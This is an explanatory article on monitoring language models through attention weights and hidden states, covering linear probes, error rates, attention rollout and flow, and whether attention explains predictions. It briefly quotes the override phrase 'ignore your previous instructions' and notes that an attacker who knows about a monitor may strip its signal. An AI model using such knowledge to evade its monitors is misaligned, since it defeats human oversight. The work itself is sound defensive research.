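# Attention Weights and Hidden States as Runtime Signals for Monitoring Language Models

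## What a Transformer computes for each token and what can be recorded

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

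While a Transformer processes a request, it produces many intermediate values that the user never sees. These include attention weights, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how much one token draws on another, and hidden states, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent each token at a given depth in the network. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can record both while the model is working, which makes them runtime signals. A monitor converts these signals into a score and raises an alarm when the score is high. The alarm may be for a hallucination (a fluent statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support), an instruction that an attacker has planted in a document, or a request for help with something harmful. A more familiar method is for a person or a second model to read the text itself. Internal signals are worth using only where they reveal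 something the text does not, or reveal it sooner or at lower cost.

### One token's path through the network

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The token "it" is a good one to follow through a decoder-only Transformer, which generates text from left to right.

The model first looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. In LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*). The row for "it" is the same in every text, because the lookup doesn't use the surrounding words. Models add information about the token's position either at this step or during attention.

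The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 7B. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward step, a small network with the same weights for every token, then works on each vector separately, so attention is the only place where tokens exchange anything. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and what leaves layer l is a running sum:

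h(l) = h(0) + all attention and feed-forward outputs of layers 1 to l

Here h(0) is the embedding, and h(l) is the token's hidden state, or activation, after layer l. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives this sum for a standard model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all layers communicate.

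The main reason to monitor hidden states is that if a model's answer depends on the network detecting that a request is dangerous, some token's hidden state has to carry that information from one layer to the next. The information can be hard to find, because the vector has thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete what earlier layers wrote. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the vector represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones. The choice of layer therefore affects the result, and reporting only the best of 32 layers can be misleading, since that layer will look good partly by luck. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, avoids this by averaging results over a fixed band, from 40% to 80% of the network's depth.

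After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, such as "was", appends it to the text and runs the network again for the new token.

### Where attention weights come from

The attention step consists of several attention heads that run side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query represents the token as a receiver of information, the key represents it as a possible source, and the value is the content it can pass on. To update "it", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, "chicken" and "road" among them: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For a whole text at once the computation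 is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all T tokens, one token per row, and d is the length of each query or key. QKᵀ is a T × T matrix with one score for each pair of tokens.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in their model, unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in magnitude. They suspect that scores this large push softmax into a region where training makes very little progress. Dividing by 8 brings the variance back to 1.

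A model cannot learn to predict the next word if it already has that word as input, so a causal mask sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity. At "it", the model therefore has no access to "tired". Jurafsky and Martin point out that the sentence could also have ended in "too wide", in which case "it" would refer to the road. The vector for "it" may therefore hold aspects of both nouns. Because of the mask, later tokens cannot change a token's hidden states or its row of attention weights, so a monitor can read their final values as soon as the model has processed the token.

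Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose that in the row for "it", leaving the other words aside, one head has a score of 2 for "chicken", 1 for "road", 0 for "it" itself and minus infinity for "tired". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and 0. Every row sums to 1, so one weight can rise only if others fall. This holds even when no earlier token is useful, and in that case much of the weight often goes to the first token, which then acts as an attention sink.

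Some newer models relax this rule. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models add a learned extra score to each row before the softmax, then discard the weight it receives (*Heads of Security*, 2026). *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes this extra score as an additional term in the denominator. With an extra score of 0 in the example above, the total would rise to 12.11 and the weights on actual words would sum to 0.92. Anyone who applies one model's attention-based score to another model has to allow for this difference.

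Finally, the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results. Its output for "it" is 0.67 times the value of "chicken", plus 0.24 times the value of "road", plus 0.09 times the value of "it" itself. A large weight on a very short value vector adds little to the output. Elhage and colleagues note more generally that a head's choice of source tokens is separable from the content it copies from them, and attention weights record only the choice of source.

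With a single head, each token would get one weighted average of everything before it, which would blur its different relations to different words. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices, which together take about as much computation as one full-width head. The original description joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a common matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head independently adding its own contribution to the residual stream. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a recording of one text contains 1,024 attention matrices. Methods such as attention rollout merge these into one token-to-token matrix.

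### What a recording contains and how large it is

The attention tensor contains all these matrices and has the shape layers × heads × T × T. Each entry is the weight from one token to another in one head of one layer. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) build their monitor from this tensor in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Hidden states have the shape layers × T × width, where width is the length of each hidden-state vector.

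For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a width of 4,096, storing the attention tensor for a text of 4,096 tokens at two bytes per number takes 32 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, about 34 GB. The hidden states take 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, about 1.1 GB. These model dimensions are common. LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B have them, as do the 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the 7B version of Olmo 3, whose dimensions appear in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

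| Length of text | Full attention tensor | All hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 34 MB | 34 MB |
| 4,096 tokens | 34 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 2,200 GB | 8.6 GB |

The gap widens because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the sequence length, while the size of the hidden states grows linearly. For a model of these dimensions, the ratio of attention weights to hidden-state values is the number of tokens divided by 128. The causal mask makes all weights above the diagonal zero, so leaving them out cuts the attention tensor by about half, but its size still grows quadratically.

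A running model already keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. For LLaMA 7B, Kannekanti and colleagues put the size of this cache at 512 KiB per token, or 2 GiB for 4,096 tokens, so storing every hidden state would add about half that amount. Their graphics card had 14.56 GiB of usable memory, less than half of what the full attention tensor takes. Mistral 7B cuts the cache to a quarter of the size by sharing each key and value head among four query heads, but the attention tensor does not shrink, because every query head still has its own attention weights.

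A monitor rarely needs the whole recording. The last token's hidden state at one layer takes 8 KB, and its attention rows from all 1,024 heads take about 8 MB at this length. Attention is harder to record than these sizes suggest, because fast serving engines never store the full attention matrix.

Many recent models also have fewer full attention matrices to record. In *Olmo 3* (2025), three of every four layers restrict attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, and the rest cover the whole text. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one full-attention layer. Gated DeltaNet layers have no softmax attention matrix because they update a fixed-size memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. Windows also make small weights harder to interpret. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) notes that in GPT-OSS, a weight of zero on the first token may mean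 only that this token has dropped out of the window. Hidden states are available after every layer in all of these designs, so they are easier to carry over to a new model than attention weights.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

A hidden state is 4,096 numbers with no labels on them, and a probe is the usual way to get an answer out of it. A probe is a small classifier that learns from a model's internal values. The linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

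score = w · h + b

At this width the probe has 4,097 learned numbers, compared with about seven billion in the model. Training it requires labeled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong. Logistic regression, a standard training method, converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Lu also tries a cruder method, which sets w to the average hidden state of correct answers minus the average hidden state of wrong ones. Binkowski and colleagues instead train a logistic regression on numbers that summarize the attention matrices.

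Someone must set a threshold before a score can trigger an alarm. Suppose a probe scores four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A harmless request above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful one below it is a false negative.

| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
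| 0.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. ROC-AUC needs no threshold because it measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means harmful requests tend to score lower than harmless ones, the opposite of what was expected.

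However, ROC-AUC is a poor measure of how useful a monitor will be in practice. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. For a monitor on a busy service, the most useful figure is usually the false negative rate at a very low false positive rate.

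### Three tests for a signal

The first test of a signal is whether it predicts the behaviour on new data. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a few hundred training examples, so its score on those examples is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. Binkowski and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. This detects memorisation but doesn't measure how the probe performs under distribution shift, because the held-out part comes from the same collection of questions. Lu runs a harder test by fitting a direction on mathematics problems and applying it unchanged to questions about film actors, then doing the same in reverse. Results of this kind deserve more weight because real users don't limit themselves to the kinds of questions in the training set.

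A signal that predicts well may still be redundant, so the next test is whether it adds to what the text already shows. A hidden-state probe may flag a request containing the words "ignore your previous instructions", but a text search would find it too. A fair trial runs a competent text monitor on the same cases and checks whether adding the signal reduces its errors. The trial should also rule out simpler explanations. Wrong answers might tend to be longer, or the model might assign them lower probability, and a probe could be detecting only these differences. Lu controls for this by removing the part of the probe's scores that answer length and average token probability can explain before computing the ROC-AUC.

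The last test is whether changing the signal changes the behaviour. *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), a set of university course slides, gives an example in which a model completes the end year of a war that lasted from 1732 to "17". The model gives the continuation "35" a probability of 0.40. Multiplying one component's output by zero lowers that probability to 0.15, so the component matters to the prediction.

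Kannekanti and colleagues tested the memory of Mistral 7B, which limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, by hiding a five-digit key in filler text and asking for it at the end. The model retrieved the key in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. To test whether the failures came from the window or from trained weights that cannot handle long distances, they turned off the window without changing the weights. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, the model then succeeded in all 59 trials, including at every distance where it had failed before, which showed that the window had caused the failures.

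The same experiment shows how an intervention can mislead. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, switching off the window made the model fail all 30 trials, even with the key close to the question, and its output degenerated into repetition. These prompts were longer than any used in its training. When an intervention takes a network that far from its usual conditions, a change in the output may show only that the network has stopped working properly.

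A monitor can work without causal evidence, because it only has to raise an alarm at the right moment. Binkowski and colleagues, for example, say that their link between attention sinks and hallucination does not establish causality. But if a signal is only a by-product of the behaviour, the next round of training, or an attacker who knows about the monitor, may remove the signal without changing the behaviour.

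## How attention rollout combines heads and layers into one token-to-token matrix

A monitor that needs one number for each pair of tokens has to combine the model's attention matrices, of which LLaMA 7B has 1,024. The last layer's matrix isn't enough on its own, because by that depth every token's vector already contains information from other tokens. For example, a high weight on "it" may reflect information about "chicken" that the vector for "it" already contains.

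Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced attention back through all the layers to the original tokens. Their simpler method, attention rollout, combines the attention weights from every head and layer into one token-to-token matrix. Researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares it with last-layer attention and a gradient-weighted version.

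### Average, mix, renormalise, multiply

Attention rollout first averages the attention matrices of all heads in each layer, which gives one matrix W per layer. Each row of W still sums to 1.

It then accounts for the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the token's existing vector. If V holds the vectors of all tokens, Abnar and Zuidema approximate the layer's result as V + WV, which equals (W + I)V. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it represents each token keeping its own content. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so dividing by 2 renormalises them:

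A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The last step multiplies these matrices across the L layers:

R = A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(1)

Row i of R contains the share of token i's final vector that rollout assigns to each input token. Information from an input token can reach token i by many paths, because it can pass through different tokens at the intermediate layers. The matrix product multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results for all paths.

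The order of the layers in the matrix product matters. If rows stand for attending tokens, the last layer belongs on the left. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation* puts the first layer on the left, so anyone reusing a formula or code should check its convention.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so the expression V + WV leaves out the value matrices, the feed-forward steps and normalisation. The equal split between a token's old and new content is also assumed rather than measured.

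### A worked example with three tokens

A small example has three tokens and two identical layers, each with two heads. In head 1, every token puts all its attention on token 1. In head 2, every token attends to the one before it, except token 1, which attends to itself.

For token 3, head 1 has the row (1, 0, 0) and head 2 has (0, 1, 0), so the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). For tokens 1 and 2, both heads have the row (1, 0, 0). Mixing equally with the identity matrix gives these rows for A:

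- token 1: (1, 0, 0)
- token 2: (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- token 3: (0.25, 0.25, 0.5)

To find token 3's row after two layers, weight the three rows by token 3's own entries and add them:

0.25 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.5 × (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)

Token 1 ranks first. With head 2 alone, token 3's row in A is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the same calculation gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so token 2 ranks first even though the model and text are the same.

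Other choices change the result just as much:

| Heads | Share kept by the residual | Layers | Token 3's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, averaged | 50% | 2 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Head 1 only | 50% | 2 | (0.75, 0, 0.25) |
| Head 2 only | 50% | 2 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
| Both, averaged | 0% | 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Both, averaged | 80% | 2 | (0.20, 0.16, 0.64) |
| Both, averaged | 50% | 10 | (0.994, 0.005, 0.001) |

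The row with no residual share corresponds to the method in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which averages the heads and multiplies the layers without adding the identity matrix. The models in that study classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, starts from the same matrices A but treats each entry as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the later token without exceeding any capacity along the way.

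A path can carry only as much as its lowest-weight edge. In the example with both heads, three paths connect token 3 to input token 1, through tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the middle layer. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results, giving 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5. The lowest weight on each path is 0.25, so the maximum flow is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Input tokens 2 and 3 each get a maximum flow of 0.5. The three flow scores add up to more than 1 because the method computes a separate maximum for each input token.

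In deeper networks, paths share edges, so adding up the capacities of each path's narrowest edge would exceed what some shared edges can carry. Attention flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as order d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, with d layers and n tokens. The rollout figure fits computing a single row, since ordinary multiplication of full matrices takes order d·n³. With 32 layers and 4,096 tokens, their two figures differ by a factor of about 500 million, so flow is impractical for monitoring long texts.

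Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that attention flow scores are Shapley values, at least layer by layer, and that raw attention weights are not, apart from a degenerate case. A Shapley value, in game theory, is a player's fair share of a joint payoff. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends flow to decoders and calls the correspondence trivial there, because the payoff is the total flow. It also argues that the original construction may violate symmetry, the rule that equal contributors receive equal shares. In both versions the payoff consists of attention, so the result doesn't establish that a token affected the model's answer.

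### The original evaluation

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small Transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" could mislead the model. The model was right 96% of the time.

The blank-out test measures a token's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Gradients measure how strongly a tiny change to the token's embedding affects the output. The table gives the average rank correlation between these two measures and the attention scores in the last layer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

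| Model and measure of importance | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, both methods clearly beat last-layer attention. However, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69 on blank-out, almost the same as rollout through all six layers. The first layer attends to the input tokens before they have mixed, so its weights need no tracing back. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews. In this more realistic case, no method came close to a useful correlation, and the sample was only 100 sentences.

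Rollout was therefore a promising idea with good results on one small model. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cautions more generally that methods of this kind reveal a model's internal routing, which may differ from a token's influence on the prediction.

### Why deep decoders pull rollout toward the first token

The verb model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, both methods would be biased towards the start of the text. They advised first normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

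In the worked example, token 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. After ten layers, token 1 has 99.4% of the weight in token 3's row. Using head 2 alone lowers this only to 98.9%, even though token 2 had the largest share with that head after two layers.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a general version for causal attention without the residual connection. As layers are added, each token's context converges exponentially toward the first token, whatever the text means. Heads that use the first token as an attention sink would speed this up, but it happens without them too.

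Real models don't behave this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to measure how much each position influences the next token in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Influence was often highest at the two ends of the text and lower in the middle. The paper compared these profiles with rollout, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles concentrated at opposite ends. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection and 0.60 for rollout with Abnar and Zuidema's equal mix. A profile with everything on the first token would also be 0.60 away if the average position of the measured influence were 60% of the way through the text.

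Replacing the fixed half with a measured share for each layer cut the distance to 0.09. Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate the attention share λ from the overall size (norm) of the hidden states before and after the attention step, and of the attention output:

λ = (‖after‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖before‖) / (2 ‖after‖)

Suppose the hidden states have size 10, the attention output has size 2, and their sum has size 10.2. Then λ is about 0.11, far below the 0.5 that standard rollout assumes. Each token keeps more of its own content, and less weight shifts toward the start of the sequence.

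This is strong evidence against the equal mix in deep decoders, but weaker evidence that the corrected version finds the important words in a particular prompt, because the profiles describe positions and are averaged over many texts. For BLOOM, MPT and Falcon, the calculation leaves out how the words affect attention and keeps only the causal mask and a distance penalty.

### Other ways to combine heads

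El and colleagues justify averaging across heads by noting that attention values in different heads always correlated positively in their models. Those models had at most two layers and two heads, and they acknowledge that a single matrix may oversimplify. In a large model, averaging can hide a specialised head. If one head out of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.96 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.03.

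Taking the maximum over heads would keep the 0.96. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares pooling rules within its own scoring method, which ranks the tokens of a passage by their importance to an answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the maximum scored 0.601, a modest lead over the mean at 0.570, and the minimum scored 0.443. But the maximum lets a single irrelevant head raise a token's score.

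Another option is to select heads by their behaviour. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that guide the rest in long chains of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model. Responses averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. For each head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, which reduces a table of nearly 18 million entries to about 21,000. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four positions later.

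Some heads concentrate this attention on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call them receiver heads and find them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. The selection is fairly stable, since a head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. Sentences about planning, uncertainty and self-checking received the most attention from the 16 strongest receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues also measured each sentence's effect on later sentences by regenerating the reasoning from that point. This effect had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the attention the sentence received, so attention can suggest which sentences to examine but can't rank them reliably. The evidence comes from only 20 responses to ten mathematics questions.

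*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses gradients to weight heads by their effect on a particular prediction. It gives each head a weight proportional to the size of its gradient and then applies rollout. Jo, Jang and Park tested this on an image classifier by showing it only the regions that each method marked as important. The classifier's confidence fell by 25.8% on average with plain rollout and by 22.1% with the better version of GMAR. Their formula also adds the identity matrix at a different point from standard rollout, so head weighting may not explain the whole gain. The main drawback for a monitor is the extra computation, because gradients require a backward pass through the network that ordinary text generation doesn't need.

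It is also possible to keep the heads separate and learn how far to trust each one. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head in every layer its own coefficient θ:

score of a source = sum over all heads of θ × (attention from the response to that source)

A source is a token or sentence in the prompt. The method learns the coefficients θ by hiding random sets of sources from the model, recording how the probability of its response changes, and fitting θ to predict those changes. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random sets each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the attention weights have to be recomputed.

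The learned scores were about as accurate as methods that repeat dozens of removals for every new response. Simple averaging did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models tested. In one example, the model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a report of a football match. Average attention gave the top score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while the learned coefficients picked out tokens related to the answer. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. This method has better support than plain averaging because it is trained on the results of interventions, but it doesn't trace indirect paths as rollout does.

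Abnar and Zuidema describe a way to study one head in a given layer while still tracing attention through the layers below. They multiply that head's matrix by the rollout of all the lower layers, where the heads are combined as usual. This preserves the head's own pattern and accounts for the information it receives from other heads in those layers.

### Correcting for the size of value vectors

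All the methods so far ignore the length of the value vectors, although a token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. A token with weight 0.2 and a value vector of length 3 contributes a vector of length 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 from a token with weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution as ‖α f(x)‖, the length of its value vector f(x) after multiplication by the head's output matrix and the attention weight α. In BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large weights. Its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little. A matrix built from weights alone would greatly exaggerate its role.

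The same approach gives a better way to combine heads. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors that all heads take from a token, then measure the length of the sum. If two heads contribute vectors of equal length in opposite directions, the vectors cancel to zero, which an average of the heads' attention weights would not reflect.

They tested the method on a German-to-English translation model by checking which source word each translated word drew on most. With the best layer for each method, the error rate against a reference alignment was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for vector lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Using lengths instead of weights reduced the error rate in both comparisons, but using the best layer instead of the average reduced it far more.

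Length still leaves out direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compare each token's contribution with the whole output of the attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation. Their method, ALTI, gives a higher score to a contribution that lies closer to the output y:

score = max(0, ‖y‖ − distance from the contribution to y)

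It measures both size and distance by summing absolute values, which keeps a few unusually large dimensions from dominating. Dividing by the total makes the token scores sum to 1.

Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 1), so that y is (2, 1) and has size 3. The first contribution is at distance 2 from y and scores 1. The second is at distance 3 and scores 0, although its length is not zero. Removing the second token would change y from (2, 1) to (3, 0), so a weakness of the score is that a token can score zero and still have an effect.

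ALTI multiplies its matrices across layers as rollout does, but it computes the residual's share from the actual vectors. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting the highest-ranked words from a text and measuring the average fall in the probability of BERT's prediction. On short film reviews, the fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for a method that multiplies vector lengths across layers, 0.223 for the best gradient method, and 0.317 for ALTI. Since ALTI does well with the same multiplication, rollout's poor score is due in large part to the matrices it multiplies. To compute ALTI, a monitor needs access to the value vectors and output matrices, which a recording of attention weights does not include.

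### The objection to summing over every path

Lan and colleagues object to multiplying the layers' attention matrices. In a 32-layer decoder, more than 10³⁶ paths connect the last of 169 tokens to the first. They argue that most of these paths carry weak signals, that token vectors become more alike with depth, and that attention spreads out as texts grow longer. Multiplication adds up all these paths, so it could accumulate noise and obscure the few connections that matter.

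MACS, an alternative to rollout, scores input tokens by how consistently they receive strong attention directly from the current token across layers. In each layer, it takes each input token's maximum attention weight over heads, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. It then multiplies the results across layers entry by entry, so the score doesn't include attention that passes through other tokens. The added 0.2 prevents a single layer with no attention to a token from reducing that token's score to zero.

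In the three-token example, the maximum over both heads gives token 3 the row (1, 1, 0) in each layer. MACS raises the 0 to 0.2, and multiplying the two layers' rows element by element gives (1, 1, 0.04), so tokens 1 and 2 tie. With head 2 alone, the result is (0.04, 1, 0.04), whereas rollout gave token 1 a share of 0.25 because token 3 can reach it through token 2. MACS discards that indirect connection along with the supposed noise.

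Lan and colleagues tested rollout and MACS on Llama 3.1 8B with 350 questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. The main metric, average precision, is 1 when a method ranks all answer tokens above the rest of the passage. Random scoring reached 0.113, rollout 0.147 and MACS 0.601. AttnLRP, a more computationally demanding method that works backwards from the output, reached 0.565. These figures are optimistic for practical use because each question counts only the generation step with the best result, which can't be identified without the correct answer.

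A separate test comes closer to measuring influence by hiding tokens from the model, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and comparing the damage to the output. The difference in damage between the two orders was 0.082 for rollout, 0.315 for MACS and 0.323 for AttnLRP. In a summarisation test with texts of up to 3,936 tokens, peak memory averaged 16.1 GB without either MACS or rollout, 18.0 GB with MACS and 42.6 GB with rollout. The rollout figure excludes texts on which rollout failed.

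The results show that standard rollout is a poor choice for this model, but they don't establish that noise from many paths is the reason. MACS also combines heads differently and drops the residual mix. The change in how heads are combined explains little of the gap, since MACS with averaged heads still scored 0.570. Rollout's low score could also come from drift toward the first token. The comparison can't separate these two explanations because it doesn't include a version of rollout with measured residual shares.

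## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often display attention weights as a heatmap over a text and treat the highlighted words as the reason for the model's output. In 2019, three papers tested this interpretation and reached different conclusions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) traced part of the disagreement to two meanings of "explanation". A faithful explanation accurately describes the computation that produced the output, while a plausible one is convincing to people. If a model calls a film review negative and the heatmap highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time", the explanation is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word, and only an experiment on the model can show whether it is faithful.

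### Comparing and replacing the weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted average of the vectors. Each prediction therefore has one row of attention weights.

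Their first experiment compared how attention and gradients rank the words. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.44 means the rankings agree on 72% of pairs. Ranges in the table cover the two classes of the task.

| Task | τ, recurrent network | τ, words processed separately |
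|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.40–0.42 | 0.75 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | 0.68 |

The model in the last column has the same kind of attention layer but processes each word without its context. Agreement is much higher for this model, which suggests that the recurrent network causes much of the mismatch. The recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the vector for "was" may carry information about "waste".

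Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the true measure of importance. They also measured importance by removing one word at a time and recording the change in output. Attention agreed only weakly with this measure too. Gradients and word removal agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

The second experiment replaced the attention weights of a trained model and kept the word vectors fixed. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

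They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output of a text classifier by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The search often found weights whose divergence was close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

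Suppose a linear classifier would give three word vectors scores of −4.1, −4.0 and −3.9. Any weighted average of the vectors scores between −4.1 and −3.9, so changing the attention weights hardly changes the prediction. The exception was records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the predictions. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few highly informative words decide these cases.

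### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained classifiers to sort Yahoo questions by topic and to predict ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes per task. They then set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.67 for "chicken", 0.24 for "road" and 0.09 for "it", setting the weight for "chicken" to zero raises "road" to 0.73 and "it" to 0.27.

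In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset. That sentence may still have been important, because a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

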